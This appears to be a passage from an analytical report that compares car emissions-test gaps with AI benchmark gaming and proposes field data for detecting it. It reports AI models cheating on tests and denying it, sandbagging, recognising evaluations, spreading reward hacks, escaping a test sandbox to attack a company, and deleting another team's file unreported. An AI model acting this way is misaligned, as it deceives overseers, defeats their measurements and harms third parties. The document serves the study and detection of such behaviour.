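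A low ceiling also hides differences between models. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026), a blog post, describes a SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard on which models from four developers were within seven points of each other, although most programmers notice larger differences. The programmers' impression is not a measurement, but saturation would produce this pattern. The weaker models would have the largest gaps between benchmark scores and field performance even if nobody had gamed the benchmark.

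### Splitting the gap with a fresh test

Controls remove some innocent explanations, and a third measurement can then show where the rest of the gap lies. For cars, an independent laboratory can repeat the official test, as TNO did in 2012. The difference between the carmaker's result and the repeat reflects mainly how the carmaker prepared and ran its test, while the difference between the repeat and the road reflects mainly the test itself. For AI, a fresh matched test can serve a similar purpose:

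public score − field result = (public score − fresh score) + (fresh score − field result)

The two cases below use invented numbers. In both, a developer releases a new model that scores 10 points higher on the public benchmark but does only 1 point better in the field.

| | Case A, old model | Case A, new model | Case B, old model | Case B, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
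| Fresh matched test | 76 | 78 | 76 | 86 |
| Field | 60 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Gap between public test and field | 20 | 29 | 20 | 29 |
| Part between public and fresh test | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Part between fresh test and field | 16 | 17 | 16 | 25 |

The gap widens by 9 points in both cases. In case A, 8 of the 9 points lie between the public test and the fresh one, so most of the improvement was specific to the published items. In case B, all 9 lie between the fresh test and the field, and the new model improves as much on items it can't have seen as on the published ones.

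The growth of the difference matters more than its initial size of 4 points. The fresh items may be slightly harder, as in the rebuilt ImageNet test, but if this lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, the effect cancels out when their results are compared. It may not cancel out when scores are close to the maximum, because slightly harder items lower a strong model's score less than a weak one's.

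Chance also limits what small tests can show. With 500 items in each test, the 8-point change in case A has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the four scores are treated as independent, so the change is probably real. With only 100 fresh items, the standard error would be about 6.4 points, and chance could easily produce the same change. Testing both models on the same items usually reduces these standard errors somewhat.

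Case A is good evidence of overfitting but not of intent, because the developer may have collected the public answers by accident. Case B doesn't clear the developer, because a fresh matched test copies the format of the public one. Suppose the benchmark always presents a tidy bug report and grades the answer by running automated tests. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar exercises, rewarding it for whatever passes such tests. The model will then do better on old and new items alike, even if its patches are no more useful to the software's maintainers. This is gaming if the developer knows that the training barely helps users, but if the developer believed that the exercises taught general skill, the same scores would show only that the benchmark was unrepresentative.

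A fourth test, which presents the same tasks in a different format, could help with case B. The Centre for Software Excellence describes a Microsoft study that rewrote SWE-bench problems as the informal chat messages programmers send to a coding assistant. The study found that existing benchmarks overestimated the agents' abilities by more than 50%. One such result can't establish gaming, because a short chat message may leave out information the model needs. A trend across successive models would be more informative. If a developer's new models keep improving on bug reports but not on equally complete chat requests, the developer has probably been training for the bug-report format, whatever its reasons.

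### How much each piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after new evidence, shows why a fresh test is better evidence about gaming than the gap alone. The numbers here are also invented, because nobody has a list of benchmarks known to be gamed or not gamed.

Suppose that developers have gamed 20% of benchmarks. The gap widens for 80% of the gamed benchmarks, but also for 40% of the others, because of harder tasks, new users and similar causes. The probability of gaming when the gap widens is then

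0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 33%

If scores drop on a fresh test for 70% of gamed benchmarks and 10% of the others, a widening gap together with such a drop raises the probability of gaming to 78%.

| | Gamed | Not gamed | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Gap widens | 160 | 320 | 33% |
| Gap widens, scores drop on fresh test | 112 | 32 | 78% |
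| Gap widens, no drop on fresh test | 48 | 288 | 14% |

The widening gap doubles the odds of gaming, and the drop on the fresh test multiplies them by seven. The last row corresponds to case B. Without a drop, gaming is less likely than it was before anyone looked at the gap, but the probability is still 14%.

The second step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group. Among benchmarks that nobody has gamed, for example, a drop on the fresh test must be just as common whether or not the gap has widened. This is unlikely, because accidental contamination raises the public score without helping users, and so causes both a widening gap and a drop. If 25% of the ungamed benchmarks with a widening gap also showed a drop, rather than 10%, there would be 80 false alarms instead of 32, and the probability of gaming would fall from 78% to 58%.

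Controls for other causes change the 40% figure, which is the share of ungamed benchmarks whose gap widens. If they reduced it to 10%, a widening gap alone would raise the probability of gaming from 20% to 67%. If users' tasks were changing so quickly that the gap widened for 70% of ungamed benchmarks, the probability would be only 22%, and the gap would be almost useless as evidence. If the starting probability were 5% instead of 20%, the same two pieces of evidence would give a probability of 42%.

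### The most telling comparisons

Comparing developers is useful because an unsuitable test should affect all of them to some degree, whereas gaming depends on what each one does. If five developers' models gain equally in the field but one gains far more on the public items than on fresh ones, the cause is probably specific to that developer. The GSM1k study found this kind of variation. Finding no variation would be less informative, since all the developers might be gaming the test in the same way.

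Comparing carmakers can help separate the effect of the test from the effect of drivers' behaviour. In the German data, Audi's gap was consistently above average under the NEDC and consistently below average under the WLTP. Its customers can't have changed their driving to suit the test, so the earlier excess must have come from how its cars performed in the NEDC. But the choice of road data can reverse a ranking. Among 2022 cars, BMW had a below-average gap of 12% and Hyundai an above-average gap of 20% in drivers' own records. In the on-board meter data that Díaz and colleagues analysed, BMW was well above average and Hyundai below it. The drivers' records covered only about 2,700 cars for that year, and the two samples probably contain different kinds of owners. AI developers also have different customers, so a fair comparison needs the same users and tasks for every model.

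A second comparison uses problems' release dates. Communications of the ACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* reports that language models do far worse on SWE-bench-Live, a newer set of problems published after their training data ended, than on the original SWE-bench. Contamination could explain this, but so could harder problems. Comparing models with different training dates can help separate the two. Suppose one model's training data end in March and another's in September. Both may have been trained on problems published in January, but only the second can have been trained on those from June. If only the first model's score drops on the June problems, contamination is a likely reason, though the second model may be better at hard problems. Problems from October can test this, because neither model can have been trained on them. If the second model's score drops on those,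 and a control group of people finds them no harder than the June ones, the model was probably trained on the June problems.

The third comparison is between benchmarks that developers advertise and ones they don't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made this comparison with existing benchmarks, but the two groups also differed in what they measured. A benchmark's makers could do better by randomly splitting their items before release, publishing one half and keeping the other secret. This borrows Kaggle's method and avoids having to match the halves for difficulty. With 500 items in each half and scores around 80%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so an 8-point advantage on the published half would be hard to attribute to chance.

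Such a split would also provide the baseline that AI benchmarks usually lack, because models trained before the release should do about equally well on both halves. If later models do better on the published half, publication must be the cause, but the questions could still have leaked into training data by accident. Evidence of gaming would be stronger if the advantage grew mainly in models from developers that advertise the benchmark, and only after they began to do so. Developers that collect similar public data but don't advertise the score would be the control group, which Reynaert and Sallee could not find among European carmakers.

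## Would the warning come early, and could it be evaded?

A warning is useful only while someone can still act on it, but matched field data and fresh tests take time to collect, and for European cars the warning came late.

### How long the warning took for cars

In German drivers' records, the gap was 7% for cars built in 2001 and 30% for those built in 2013. It was about 12% in 2007, based on the growth rates in the 2014 edition of the ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road*, by Mock, Tietge and colleagues. The gap therefore grew by a little under one percentage point a year up to 2007, and by about three points a year afterwards.

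| Year | Event | Years since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The gap starts to grow faster | 0 |
| 2012 | The ICCT publishes the first estimate of the trend | 5 |
| 2014 | Adoption of the WLTP | 7 |
| 2017 | The first new models take the WLTP | 10 |
| 2019 | EU law orders the monitoring of fuel use on the road | 12 |
| 2021 | On-board fuel meters become compulsory | 14 |
| 2024 | First official meter data | 17 |
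| 2030 | Possible start of corrections to carmakers' CO2 results | 23 |

The carmakers met the EU's 2015 limit in 2013, so they had the full benefit of their official values before anything changed. By then the gap was costing the average driver about €450 a year in fuel, and Mock and colleagues thought the Dutch government might be losing more than €3.4 billion a year in tax. The ICCT's figures may not have hastened the new test, the WLTP, by much. It was adopted only about two years after them, so work on it had probably started earlier.

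The data would have allowed an earlier warning. The ICCT's first estimate used 28,000 entries from Spritmonitor, or about 2,800 for each year of build. Assuming the gaps of individual cars had a standard deviation of 15 points, the year-to-year change would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. A rise of three points a year would have been detectable by 2009 or 2010, but nobody had yet made the comparison.

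How large a rise should have triggered an alarm is less clear. Before 2007, when there was no binding limit, the gap grew slowly, at about the same rate as under the WLTP today. A threshold of half a point a year would have triggered an alarm in the early 2000s and would trigger one now, while a threshold of two points would have caught only the acceleration after 2007. The lower threshold gives an earlier warning, but changes in the weight of cars or in who drives them would also trigger it.

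### The delay in the meter data

Official meter data still arrive slowly. In June 2026, the latest analysis by Díaz and colleagues had readings from about 42% of the cars registered in 2021, 33% of those from 2022 and only 13% of those from 2023 (not counting zero-emission cars). Most readings come from workshops, and the data ended in 2023, so cars registered that year had at most twelve months to come in for a service.

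Carmakers send each year's readings to the Commission during the following year, and publication takes longer. The first release, in 2024, covered cars registered in 2021. The newest, in September 2026, added cars registered in 2024, about 20 months after the last of them were registered. Wireless transmission should shorten the delay.

Early readings are also less reliable. The first batch overstated the gap for 2021 cars by about four points, which is more than the gap would grow in several years at the current rate. Anyone who had acted on that reading would have been reacting mostly to which cars were in the batch.

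### How much delay AI could tolerate

AI models don't stay current for 20 months. METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers that model's successor and is dated 3 September, ten weeks later. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists GPT-6.2 Astra under 17 November, eleven weeks after that.

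Benchmarks last only a little longer than models. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped recommending it 18 months later, in February 2026. METR's comparison with maintainers, the best evidence of a widening gap on that benchmark, also came out in 2026. Models can reach the top of newer tests even faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98% to 100% on three benchmarks, so later models' scores on them have almost no room to rise further above field performance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

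The tolerable delay depends on the decision. A company choosing between models needs field results within a few weeks, before the next release. Judging a benchmark allows more time. Suppose the benchmark lasts 78 weeks and a developer releases a model every ten weeks. A trend takes at least three models to show, and the third appears in week 20. For the warning to come by week 39, halfway through the benchmark's life, field results must be ready within 19 weeks of a model's release, or a little over four months. With the 20-month delay of the car data, the warning would come about half a year after the benchmark was retired.

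Even four months would have been too slow for SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score went from 23% to 80% in eight months. Results that arrive a year or two late can't serve as an early warning, but they can still show whether a developer's scores tend to overstate how well its models perform, since a company's habits probably outlast any one model.

### Behaviour that the field measure doesn't record

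If a product behaves well only when tested, a gap will appear only if the field measure records the behaviour that changes. Measuring fuel use on the road would not have exposed Volkswagen, whose software concealed nitrogen oxide emissions. The equivalent in AI is an agent that completes the user's task but does damage along the way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. A field measure that counts completed requests would record this as a success, so there would be no gap even if the agent behaved perfectly in official tests.

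The available records of misconduct in actual use are rough. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, and rates 121 of them as severe. An AI classifier sorted the incidents into categories. The reports are unverified and leave out anything users didn't notice. Nobody knows how many agent runs they came from, so they don't give a rate. If reports doubled in a year, agents might be behaving worse, or people might be using twice as many of them.

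Asking models whether they cheated would not reliably reveal it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked had attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not consistently admit this when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

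Even two tests of similar conduct can disagree. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated scenarios, where the filters that normally block such activity were switched off. Astra's 0% may be accurate for OpenAI's scenario but a poor guide to other situations. Neither test measured behaviour in the field, so neither shows how often customers encounter it.

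### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected a test, but language models may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of tests and of real use and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. AUC here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models in the study.

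Being asked the question leads a model to think about tests, so Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's traffic.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be observed. It also cites a finding that the awareness models express in words has little effect on their behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert misconduct, and suppressing that reasoning increased it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator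 declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Whether a model can tell tests from real use probably matters less for ordinary benchmarks of ability, because a model that does its best in both leaves no gap. The danger is greater for tests of conduct, where the model may know which behaviour the tester wants to see. If it behaves that way only when tested, a measure of completed tasks would miss the gap.

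### Doing worse on purpose

A developer or a model may also have a reason to want a low score. If a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would delay a release or bring restrictions, gaming the test means deliberately underperforming on it. Researchers call this sandbagging, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that it could lead regulators to underestimate what models can do.

Sandbagging reverses the sign of the gap. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks and succeeds at 65% of similar work for its users. If it tried its best on the benchmark, its score would be 5 points above its field result. If it deliberately scores 50%, its field result is 15 points above its score. Someone checking only for scores that exceed field performance would find this reassuring. Something similar happened with cars in 2018, when carmakers had a reason to declare high WLTP values and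 the gap looked smaller than it was.

A field result above the benchmark score doesn't establish sandbagging either. Users may have a better harness than the testers or correct the model's mistakes as they go, and a strict benchmark grader may reject sound answers. One check for sandbagging comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should score about 25%. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so a score of 10% would mean the person knew many of the answers and avoided them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so this check may miss them.

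### When the model exploits the test

A model can also raise its score by exploiting flaws in the tasks. This fits the definition of gaming used for cars, except that the product itself does the gaming, possibly against its developer's wishes.

Cheating can make the official result impossible to determine. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR uses software tasks for this, over 100 according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness, so the estimate depends on how one counts the attempts that involved cheating.

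| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Nobody could calculate a meaningful gap between benchmark and field performance from such a wide range, however good the field data. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may be too harsh, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report before publication, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

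Cheating can substantially inflate ordinary benchmark scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, and cheating inflated scores as much as fivefold. Earlier audits of one cybersecurity benchmark had put cheating at 0.3% of all attempts, or 3.4% of successful ones. If users' work offered no such shortcuts, the 15-point difference would appear as a gap between benchmark scores and field performance.

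Gray Swan's December 2026 figures show how much cheating rates differ between models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports the rates for all but Gray Swan's newest models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
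| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be explained by uncertainty of this size. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

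Such differences make developers harder to compare. If one company's models have an unusually large gap on an unaudited benchmark, the company may have trained for the test, or its agents may cheat more. These two causes need different remedies, because fresh items won't help if the agent can exploit the new test in the same way.

A low rate is also ambiguous. Claude Opus's rate fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5, which could be a real improvement. But METR warns that if future models show far fewer faults, "models may have learned to evade detection". Only a record of conduct in the field could help distinguish between these explanations. If test rates kept falling while verified incidents per thousand runs stayed level, the gap between conduct in tests and conduct in the field would be widening.

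### Gaming the field measure

Once money depends on field results, developers have an incentive to raise them too. The easiest way is to choose which requests the model receives. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its field success rate is 70%. If the developer's software sends many of the hard requests to another model, so that 80% of the remaining ones are easy, the rate rises to 82%. The gap shrinks by 12 points with no change in the model. Developers also have honest reasons to do this, such as saving money on simple requests, so an observer couldn't infer the motive from the change in the rate.

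Counting accepted outputs as successes also weakens the warning, because cheats can be accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible checks would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

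A company whose telemetry counts acceptances would record successful cheating as good work. If cheating then spread among its agents, its recorded success rate in the field could rise and the gap with benchmark scores could narrow while the work got worse. Vaid's experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary companies, but they make a rising acceptance rate weak evidence of better work unless someone later checks a sample of the accepted work.

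Fuel meters could face the same pressure. No penalty depends on their readings yet, but the correction under consideration for 2030 would use them to adjust each carmaker's CO2 results. Carmakers supply the meters, and a low reading within the permitted error would then be worth money to them. Carmakers could also respond in ways that help, such as by persuading owners of plug-in hybrids to charge more often. The main advantage of using a field measure as a target is that some of the ways to improve it also improve the product.

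### What the indicator catches, misses and misreads

The outcome depends as much on the field measure as on the kind of gaming.

| Gaming | Field measure | Effect on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the benchmark's items | Checked success at users' tasks | Widens | Caught, though it may be accidental |
| Exploiting flaws in the benchmark's tasks | Checked success at users' tasks | Widens | Caught |
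| Exploiting flaws in tests and in real work | Accepted outputs | Little or none | Missed |
| Good conduct only in tests | Completed tasks | None | Missed |
| Good conduct only in tests | Verified incidents per run | Widens | Caught |
| Deliberate underperformance in tests | Checked success at users' tasks | Narrows or reverses | Misread as a cautious score |
| Steering easy work to the model | Raw success rate | Narrows | Misread as progress |

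Two kinds of gaming can also cancel out. If memorised answers add 10 points to a model's benchmark score and easier requests add 10 points to its field success rate, the gap doesn't change, even though both numbers are too high.

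## What field data on AI systems would be needed

An indicator can only detect the kinds of gaming that show up in its field data. The European monitoring of car fuel consumption is the most complete working example of collecting such data, and most of its parts have an AI equivalent.

| Part of the system | For cars | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory recorder | A fuel meter in every new combustion car and plug-in hybrid | A record in a fixed format for every sampled task |
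| Common unit | Grams of CO2 per km, in the test and on the road | Share of tasks completed to the same standard, in the test and in use |
| Link to the tested product | The vehicle identification number leads to the car's official value | A version number leads to the model and harness that earned the score |
| Known coverage | Registrations show how many cars are missing | A count of all tasks, including abandoned ones |
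| Publication by maker | The gap for each manufacturer and fuel type | The gap for each developer and type of task |
| Rule for acting on the result | Checks on cars in use, and possibly a correction from 2030 | A set amount of widening that triggers a fresh test or an audit |

The need for known coverage is easy to overlook because a huge sample looks convincing even when nobody knows what it leaves out. The EEA's latest dataset covers 9.9 million vehicles, but analysts could tell that BMW was nearly absent from the 2023 data only because they knew how many BMWs had been registered. If an AI company reports a success rate for a million tasks without saying how it chose them, readers cannot check whether some kinds of task are missing.

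The European Union's CO2 regulation (2025) already provides part of a rule for acting on such a gap. It requires national authorities to check samples of cars in use and look for anything that artificially improves a car's test performance. They can use the meter data to help guide the search, and if they find such a feature, they must have the official values corrected. This is close to the view that only direct inspection can establish gaming, because the authority still has to find the feature.

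### The correction planned for 2030

The regulation also provides for a possible automatic response to a growing gap. By 31 December 2026 the Commission must publish a method for using the meter data to adjust each carmaker's average CO2 emissions from 2030, and assess whether the method is feasible. The method could need further legislation to take effect. A growing gap would then raise the emissions counted against a carmaker's unchanged limit, which has much the same effect as a stricter limit.

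Dornoff and colleagues proposed a design for this in 2024. It takes each carmaker's gap in 2021 and 2022 as a baseline and corrects only for growth beyond it:

corrected value = (official value × (1 + recent gap) + past excess) / (1 + baseline gap)

In their example, a carmaker's petrol cars have an average official value of 80 g/km in 2027. The baseline gap is 12%, but the gap rose to 16% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, so the recent gap averages 18%. The calculation has three steps:

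1. The estimated road emissions in 2027 are 80 × 1.18, or 94.4 g/km.
2. Cars sold in 2023 had an official value of 100 g/km and a gap 4 points above the baseline, so each emitted 4 g/km too much. Spreading the excess from 95,000 cars over the 100,000 sold in 2027 adds 3.8 g/km.
3. Dividing the total of 98.2 by 1.12 gives a corrected value of 87.7 g/km.

The carmaker must therefore add 7.7 g/km to its official value. About 4.3 of that comes from the estimated gap of the 2027 cars and 3.4 from the debt left by the 2023 cars. If it sold only these cars and its official value exactly met its limit, the penalty of €95 per gram per car would be €73 million.

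The baseline favours carmakers that already had a large gap. From 2021 to 2023, the gap averaged 26% for Renault and 9% for Toyota. Renault's counted emissions would not rise if its gap stayed at 26%, while an increase from 9% to 12% would raise Toyota's by almost 3%, before any past excess is added. A carmaker that had used every loophole by 2021 could keep the benefit.

Measurement errors would also become expensive. In the example, an error of four points in the recent gap, as in the first batch of meter data, would add 2.9 g/km and lead to €27 million in penalties for 100,000 cars.

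The correction would apply whatever caused the gap to grow, including a change in who buys the cars. This is defensible because the correction is meant to recover missing CO2 savings, which doesn't require proof of gaming. An automatic deduction from an AI benchmark score would be harder to justify, because users' tasks change much faster than driving does. A widening gap in AI is better used to trigger an audit.

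Plug-in hybrids may get a separate correction. *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* (Potter) reports that the Commission has published no timetable for completing adoption of its proposed delay. The European Parliament's Environment Committee also supports freezing the utility factor until the end of 2029, but on stricter terms. According to *Industrie automobile* (Leroy, 2026), the freeze would cover only hybrids built in Europe with an electric range of at least 120 km. These cars would also have to reduce their available power if the owner had not plugged them in during the last 750 km.

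From 2030, the committee's version would update the factor every year from data on actual use, and carmakers' averages could be corrected afterwards. The Parliament was planning another vote on the wider package in December, according to *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* (Durán, 2026).

### Wireless reporting under Euro 7

Dornoff and colleagues estimated that it takes three years to collect reasonably complete meter data on one year's cars through workshops and inspections. Euro 7, the EU's new emissions standard, should shorten this delay. Since 29 November 2026, it has required new car models to send their meter readings to the manufacturer wirelessly. Díaz and colleagues expect the delay before a car's first reading to fall substantially from 2027. Battery-electric cars are exempt from the meter requirement in the first stage.

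Annual reporting can delay field data even when transmission is fast. Under the rules in the European Environment Agency's *Real world emissions for cars and vans*, manufacturers and countries report each calendar year's data by 1 April of the following year, so a reading that reaches the manufacturer in January can take up to 15 months to reach the agency. An AI system with instant telemetry but annual reports would have the same delay.

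Euro 7 also requires cars to monitor their own pollutant emissions, which could detect the kind of gap between test and road emissions that exposed Volkswagen. A European Commission staff document says the data would help authorities choose which vehicles to test. But it says the EU has no rules yet for receiving, processing and storing these data, and proposes a shared platform.

The data still passes through the manufacturer. The European Union's implementing rules let carmakers send the pollutant data through their own infrastructure if it meets United Nations cybersecurity requirements. Inspection centres provide some independent control over the fuel consumption data. They can read the same meter later, and because its totals only increase, an inspector could spot a wireless reading that was too high or out of sequence. This would not show whether the meter itself is accurate.

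### A minimum record for each AI task

Each sampled task needs its own record because AI tasks vary too much to be captured by two running totals, which are all a car's fuel meter needs. In the invented example below, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and harness | Exact model version, harness version 14, medium effort | Links the task to a benchmark score earned under known conditions |
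| Task type and difficulty | Bug fix, estimated at two hours for a developer without AI | Separates better work from easier work |
| Success | Merged on 3 March, failed at 30 days | Gives the early and the final outcome |
| Who judged it and when | Maintainer on 3 March, independent reviewer on 5 April | Shows how far to trust the judgement |
| Later reversal or repair | Reversed on 20 March because it broke foreign invoices | Catches bad work that someone accepted |
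| Human time | 10 minutes to write the request, 25 to review, 70 to repair | Shows whether the agent saved any time |
| Sampling probability | 1 in 200 | Lets analysts restore the true mix of tasks |

On 3 March, the change appears to have saved 85 minutes, because the developer spent 35 minutes on a task that would otherwise take two hours. By April, the total human time has risen to 105 minutes, which reduces the saving to 15. Telemetry that stops when the developer accepts the change would record the saving as 85 minutes.

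Someone must estimate a task's difficulty before the agent starts, because people tend to judge a task as easy once they have seen it done. The independent reviewer should not know which model did the work. An extra field for damage or unauthorised actions would record misconduct even when the agent completes its task.

Field data need to include each record's sampling probability whenever analysts deliberately sample some kinds of task at a higher rate than others. Suppose users give a model 90,000 easy tasks and 10,000 hard ones, and it succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. Its true success rate is 86%. An analyst who samples 1% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones gets 900 easy records and 1,000 hard ones, and the success rate in that sample is about 69%. The analyst can use the sampling probabilities to count each easy record as 100 tasks and each hard one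 as 10, which brings the estimate back to 86%.

### From a merged change to 30 days later

A coding agent's change can reasonably count as a success if the project merges it and, 30 days later, nobody has reversed it or had to repair a fault it caused. Software projects already record merges and most reversals. Identifying repairs takes more judgement, because a developer may edit the same lines only to add a feature.

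The sample has to include every task given to the agent, whether or not it led to a merged change. These invented figures show why.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes merged | 700 | 800 |
| Still sound after 30 days | 630 | 704 |
| Success among merged changes | 90% | 88% |
| Success among all tasks started | 63% | 70% |

The new model completed 74 more tasks successfully, and its extra merges probably included harder work. Data on merged changes alone would make it look slightly worse.

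Thirty days is a compromise, because some faults take longer to appear but a longer wait would make the warning late. Two weeks of sampling, 30 days of waiting and two weeks of review already take a little over eight weeks, just short of the ten or eleven weeks between OpenAI's recent releases. Code that nobody runs will survive however bad it is, and a company that stops checking its software will find fewer faults. Tracking human-written changes in the same projects would help detect weaker checking, which should raise their survival rate too.

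Survival can't be measured on a benchmark because nobody uses the patches. To compare benchmark and field results on the same measure, independent reviewers could judge a sample of benchmark patches by the standard they apply to field changes, much as METR did with project maintainers.

### How many tasks a 3-point change requires

The number of tasks needed for each model is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

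Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' success rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Success rates | Tasks per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 53% | about 4,350 |
| 70% and 73% | about 3,550 |
| 90% and 93% | about 1,350 |
| 70% and 76% | about 860 |

Detecting a change from 70% to 73% takes about 7,100 tasks in all. A large AI provider could sample that many in minutes. But a company that gives its agent 20 tasks a day would need more than eight months of working days for each model, so most customers would have to pool their data.

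The formula assumes the tasks are independent, but tasks from one company resemble each other. A standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per company and r is the correlation between them. With 20 tasks per company and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample nearly doubles, to about 6,900 tasks per model. Randomly splitting each company's tasks between the old and new models avoids most of this increase, because differences between companies then affect both models.

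Missing outcomes are a bigger problem than a small sample. If the 30-day result is unknown for 10% of tasks, the true success rate could lie anywhere within a 10-point range. Collecting more tasks with the same 10% missing would not narrow that range, so missing outcomes could still account for all of a 3-point change.

The difference between two scores on a 500-item benchmark has its own standard error of about 2.5 points, so even perfect field data could not show that a 3-point widening of the gap was more than chance variation on the benchmark's items. Detecting such small changes reliably requires a larger benchmark as well as thousands of field tasks.

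### What AI companies already measure

AI companies hold enormous amounts of usage data, but the published analyses mostly describe what people use AI for and contain little about whether the work proved sound.

| Source | What it can show | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Clio and Economic Index | Which tasks people give Claude | Outcomes checked outside the conversation |
| OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT use | Topics, purposes and signs of satisfaction | Whether the answer was right or useful later |
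| Routing platforms | Which models customers choose and keep using | Whether tasks succeeded |
| Acceptance rates in coding tools | Which suggestions developers keep | Later repairs and reversals |
| Replays of real requests | How old and new models handle the same request | What the user would have done next |
| Incident reports | How systems fail in use | The number of runs without an incident |

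Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, strip out private details and group similar ones. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations. The Economic Index applies this approach to work by matching conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks. In 2026 Anthropic added estimates of task success, which would be the most valuable part for an indicator. But Claude made these estimates from the transcripts, which can't show that a change broke three weeks later. AI judges can also be too generous, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects.

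OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT also relied on automatic classifiers, so researchers did not have to read users' messages. One classifier detected signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. This measure is closer to an outcome, but people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

Routing platforms such as OpenRouter pass customers' requests to models from many developers. They can therefore compare competing models by the same measures, which no single developer can do. If customers keep returning to a model, it probably has some value to them, but price and speed also affect their choice. Companies that buy directly from a developer don't appear in the platforms' data.

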